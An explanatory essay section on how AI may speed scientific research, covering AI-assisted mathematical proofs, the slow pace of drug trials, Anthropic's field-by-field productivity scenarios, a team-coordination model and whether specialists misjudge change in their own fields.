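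## Scientific research: what specialists in each field know

Aghion and Bunel point out that AI could raise growth permanently by speeding up science. In economists' models, the predicted speedup in discovery ranges from almost none by 2030 in Anthropic's scenarios to a runaway acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

Forecasting how AI will affect scientific research depends partly on facts that neither AI researchers nor economists usually have. An AI researcher may know when a system will be able to propose a good experiment, and an economist may know what a new drug is worth, but a biologist knows how long cells take to grow, which measurements nobody has made, and what a regulator will require before a trial can start. These facts differ so much between fields that a single forecast for all of science means little.

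### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no lab or clinical experiments, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI system can therefore try thousands of arguments and get immediate feedback on which ones work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

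On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

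On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

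AI researchers had expected results of this stature to come decades later. Mathematicians have a mixed record, judging by Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist and the best-known of them to make dated predictions. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), he wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, properly used, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, which was close and, if anything, cautious. But when Epoch AI released its FrontierMath test in November 2024, Tao thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", and the best score reached 94 percent in less than two years.

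Specialists were also wrong about some of the mathematics. Many results in computer science assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. A forecaster who had asked the leading experts which problems computers would never solve much faster would have got a confident but false answer.

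Mathematicians could still have told forecasters what they knew about their own field: their work needs no experiments, volunteers were translating more and more of it into Lean, and a machine could then check an AI's attempts at almost no cost. With hindsight, those facts were a more reliable sign of rapid progress than anyone's guess at a date.

Mathematics has a slow step too, because people have to read the results. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to the conference's pages, its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the 2027 edition has 1,665. The conference now requires a video of an author explaining each paper.

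### Biology and medicine

Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics before he moved into AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up that would begin only once the "country of geniuses" exists. The essay lists slow experiments, missing data and human rules among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, but argues that clever enough scientists will find ways around many of them.

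Drug researchers mostly object that he underestimates what happens after a discovery. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an industry association, measured this in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*.

| Stage | Average length | Candidates that pass | Left from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52.0 percent | 52 |
| Phase II, first real test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 28.9 percent | 15 |
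| Phase III, large trials | 3.3 years | 57.8 percent | 8.7 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 90.6 percent | 7.9 |

The stages add up to 10.5 years. If the geniuses designed a perfect drug on their first day and trials ran at their usual pace, the typical patient would get it after Amodei's ten years were over.

Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who work on computational drug discovery, calculated in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) that reducing trial failures would be worth more than making discovery faster or cheaper. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe made a similar point that year in *AI and Drug Discovery*. Most failures happen because researchers chose the wrong biological target or the drug does something unexpected in the body, but much of the AI work has gone into designing molecules, an earlier and easier step.

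Amodei anticipated the objection about trials, and argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any benefit. The COVID-19 vaccines support his argument, since they went from first injection to authorisation in under a year, but they were also unusually easy to test. Pfizer's main trial could finish after 170 of its roughly 43,000 participants had fallen ill, which took only months during a pandemic. Researchers testing a treatment to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait to see who develops it, and no amount of intelligence can make participants age faster. Clinicians are the right people to judge which diseases resemble COVID-19 in this respect.

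Early results for AI-designed drugs fit the sceptics' account fairly well. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, far above the usual rate. Of the roughly ten molecules that had completed phase II, about 40 percent passed, which they considered comparable to the industry's record. If AI raised the phase I rate to 85 percent and changed nothing else, approvals would rise from 7.9 to 12.9 per 100 candidates, a valuable improvement but well short of tenfold.

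Two drugs show how uneven the evidence is. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This type of success would count against Lowe's view, though each group had fewer than 20 people. Takeda's zasocitinib, which its designers found with physics simulations and machine learning, has done well in much larger psoriasis trials. But another company's drug had already shown that blocking the same target works, so zasocitinib's success is little evidence that AI can pick targets.

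Zitnik reports that by August 2026, AI systems had produced several findings that laboratories confirmed, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis was "still often anecdotal".

Data are the other constraint. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Drug researchers have no comparable archive of what candidate drugs do in patients. AI may also draw scientists towards subjects that have such archives. AAP's *ai is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies* describes research in which papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than other papers. The researchers suggest that AI works best where there is plenty of existing information.

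Amodei's forecast isn't due yet, and whether it comes true will depend on what counts as progress. A tenfold increase in laboratory findings seems possible if AI can direct experiments. A tenfold increase in approved treatments within a decade would require better drugs and much shorter trials, and knowledge of AI gives him no special insight into how much regulators and clinicians can shorten them.

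### Estimating the work that needs no laboratory

In November 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to put such differences into numbers for many fields at once, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff led the work. (Ben Jones is not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model.)

The estimates start from SciNet, a dataset Althoff built with Cristian Alamos that divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields, 7,262 tasks and 90,583 steps, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). For each task, it records the hours a researcher spends on it each year, the regulations that apply, and how well it suits reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. The design follows O\*NET, but a language model wrote the descriptions. The team then checked them against thousands of papers and a collection of laboratory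 protocols, so working scientists contributed mainly through work they had already published.

The economists then asked how much more research the same budget would buy under different assumptions about AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results.

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times present output | 15 to 16 times |
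| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Biology and materials science also fall in the three-to-four range. Researchers in these laboratory sciences spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work, which explains most of the difference between fields.

Chemistry shows how a share of 40 percent leads to such a low ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones argues that three things determine what AI does for a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A simplified calculation, with an invented cost for AI, needs only these three:

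1. *Share.* AI does the 60 percent of chemistry that isn't physical.
2. *Productivity.* It does that work at one-sixteenth of the present cost.
3. *Bottlenecks, strong version.* Every project needs as much laboratory work as before. A project that used to cost 1 now costs 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/16, or 0.44. The same budget pays for 2.3 times as many projects.
4. *Bottlenecks, weaker version.* Chemists can partly replace experiments with analysis, for instance by simulating a hundred compounds and making only the best three. With an elasticity of substitution of one-half, a common way to express this, the cost is (0.4 × √1 + 0.6 × √(1/16))², or 0.30. The budget pays for 3.3 times as many.

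If every project needed the same laboratory work at the same price, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level (1/0.4), even with free AI. Anthropic's estimate is higher, so its model must allow for fewer or cheaper experiments per project. How far chemists can reduce the number or price of experiments depends on the chemistry, and probably varies between a chemist who designs catalysts and one who tests water samples.

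The same calculation for other fields shows how much depends on a small physical share.

| Physical share of the work | Output if each project needs the same experiments | Output if analysis can partly replace them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 16 times |
| 5 percent | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| 20 percent | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 40 percent | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 percent | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If computer scientists spent 5% of their time on physical work, such as wiring up robots, their potential gain would fall from 16 times to between 9 and 12 times. An error of a few percentage points in SciNet could therefore change the estimate for computer science a good deal, but it would matter much less for chemistry.

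Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts. They leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials, as well as the quality of the hypotheses. Hours of work are also a poor measure of waiting time. A trial that follows patients for five years may need little staff time in the fourth year, but that year still has to pass. Medicine would therefore probably benefit later than the scenarios suggest.

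Scientists' current use of AI fits the general pattern. Gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time but accounts for only 11.5 percent of research sessions with Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). *AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). If scientists already produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, better ideas alone will add less and less.

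### Two thresholds

Even in computer science, the 15-fold scenario requires AI to carry out whole research projects, which are usually done by teams. *Organizing Intelligence*, by the economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and the AI researcher Shane Legg, all at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two abilities needed for such work. *Competence* is skill at a task such as coding or writing, and *coordination* is the ability to work well with others by passing on information intact and keeping to a common goal. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reported this model alongside Anthropic's scenarios, but the model is a theory of firms and gives no estimates for individual sciences.

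In the model, more competent workers produce more each, but the best size for a team stays the same. Coordination changes that size. In the paper's worked example, the most productive team has

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *y*) − 1

members, where *y* is the team's average coordination. A score of 0.75, typical of people in the example, gives a team of 6. A score of 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1 the limit disappears, and each addition to the team makes everyone more productive. AI that passed most humans in competence would change prices and wages gradually, but AI that crossed the coordination threshold could suddenly replace many small organisations with a few enormous ones.

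Today's systems seem to be well below it. *Organizing Intelligence* cites tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. A benchmark that tests one model at a time would miss this weakness. People who run research groups are well placed to say how much of their work is coordination, which SciNet's list of separate tasks may understate.

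### A neuroscientist and an economist

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who studies how artificial systems become intelligent, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, spent a year working out why their fields disagree. This work resulted in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025). They describe the process in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, published in Transformer.

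Their model has two sectors, *physical* and *intelligence*, in place of the economist's usual capital and labour. Physical work changes the world, and intelligence work makes it possible to do that well. Each needs the other, so extra intelligence helps less as physical work becomes the constraint, an effect they call saturation. AI gets cheaper much faster than machinery, so firms automate intelligence work first and people move into physical jobs.

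Wages can then rise and later fall as automation spreads. An example with the same two sectors and invented numbers shows why. The economy has 100 workers and 100 units of machinery, and final output is the harmonic mean of physical and intelligence output, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Each extra worker in the physical sector adds less output than the last because they all share the same machines.

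| Intelligence tasks automated | Wage if AI can do twice the thinking of the whole workforce | Wage if AI can do ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 20 percent | 115 | 127 |
| 50 percent | 119 | 148 |
| 80 percent | 111 | 167 |
| All | 97 | 180 |

In the middle column, wages start to fall once AI does a little over 40 percent of intelligence tasks. Until then, the extra output raises wages more than the crowding of workers into physical jobs lowers them. In the right-hand column, AI is so plentiful that physical work becomes scarce and valuable, and wages never start to fall. The turning point therefore depends on how much AI there is, how much machinery there is, and how far one sector's output can replace the other's.

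Output also saturates in the same example. With everything automated, AI that can do ten times the workforce's thinking gives an output of 182. Ten times as much AI raises this only to 198, and no amount can raise it above 200.

An AI researcher working alone might have left machinery out of Kording and Marinescu's model, and an economist might have treated AI as just another machine. Using the model still requires a number for how far intelligence can replace physical work. That number differs between chemistry, nursing and building, so specialists in each field would need to estimate it.

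### Do specialists underrate change in their own field?

People who have spent a career on difficult work have reasons to believe it will stay difficult. Their status and income depend on it, and they know the work's complications. AI researchers predicted that their own kind of work would be among the last that machines took over, and Tao, who follows AI closely, overestimated how long FrontierMath would remain difficult for AI. A forecaster who had averaged experts' opinions would have failed to predict the events of autumn 2026.

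Scientists who have been surveyed do not seem complacent, however. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98 percent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. In Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists, about 40 percent expected AI to carry out entire research projects on its own by 2030 and 64 percent by 2035, while 16 percent thought it never would. Both groups already used AI, and both studies came from companies that sell it, so the scientists who expect least from AI are probably missing. Still, the surveys show that people can know a field in depth and expect it to change quickly.

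Drug researchers also have a long record to support their caution. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over part of that time, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper. Each advance removed one obstacle and left the others in place. Radiologists were right for a similar reason when they said that reading scans was only part of their job.

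The two records differ because the mathematicians were forecasting AI, while the drug researchers were describing trials and biology, which they observe directly. The mathematicians misjudged how soon a machine would be able to reason as well as they do. AI could still prove the drug researchers wrong, for example by predicting toxicity well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials, but someone would have to show how AI shortens a particular step.

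Specialists also know which results matter. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist, built a toolkit with Claude for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Claude-shaped science* that many of the connections were correct but of little interest until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about. Counting correct results would have made progress look rapid in all of those fields from the start.
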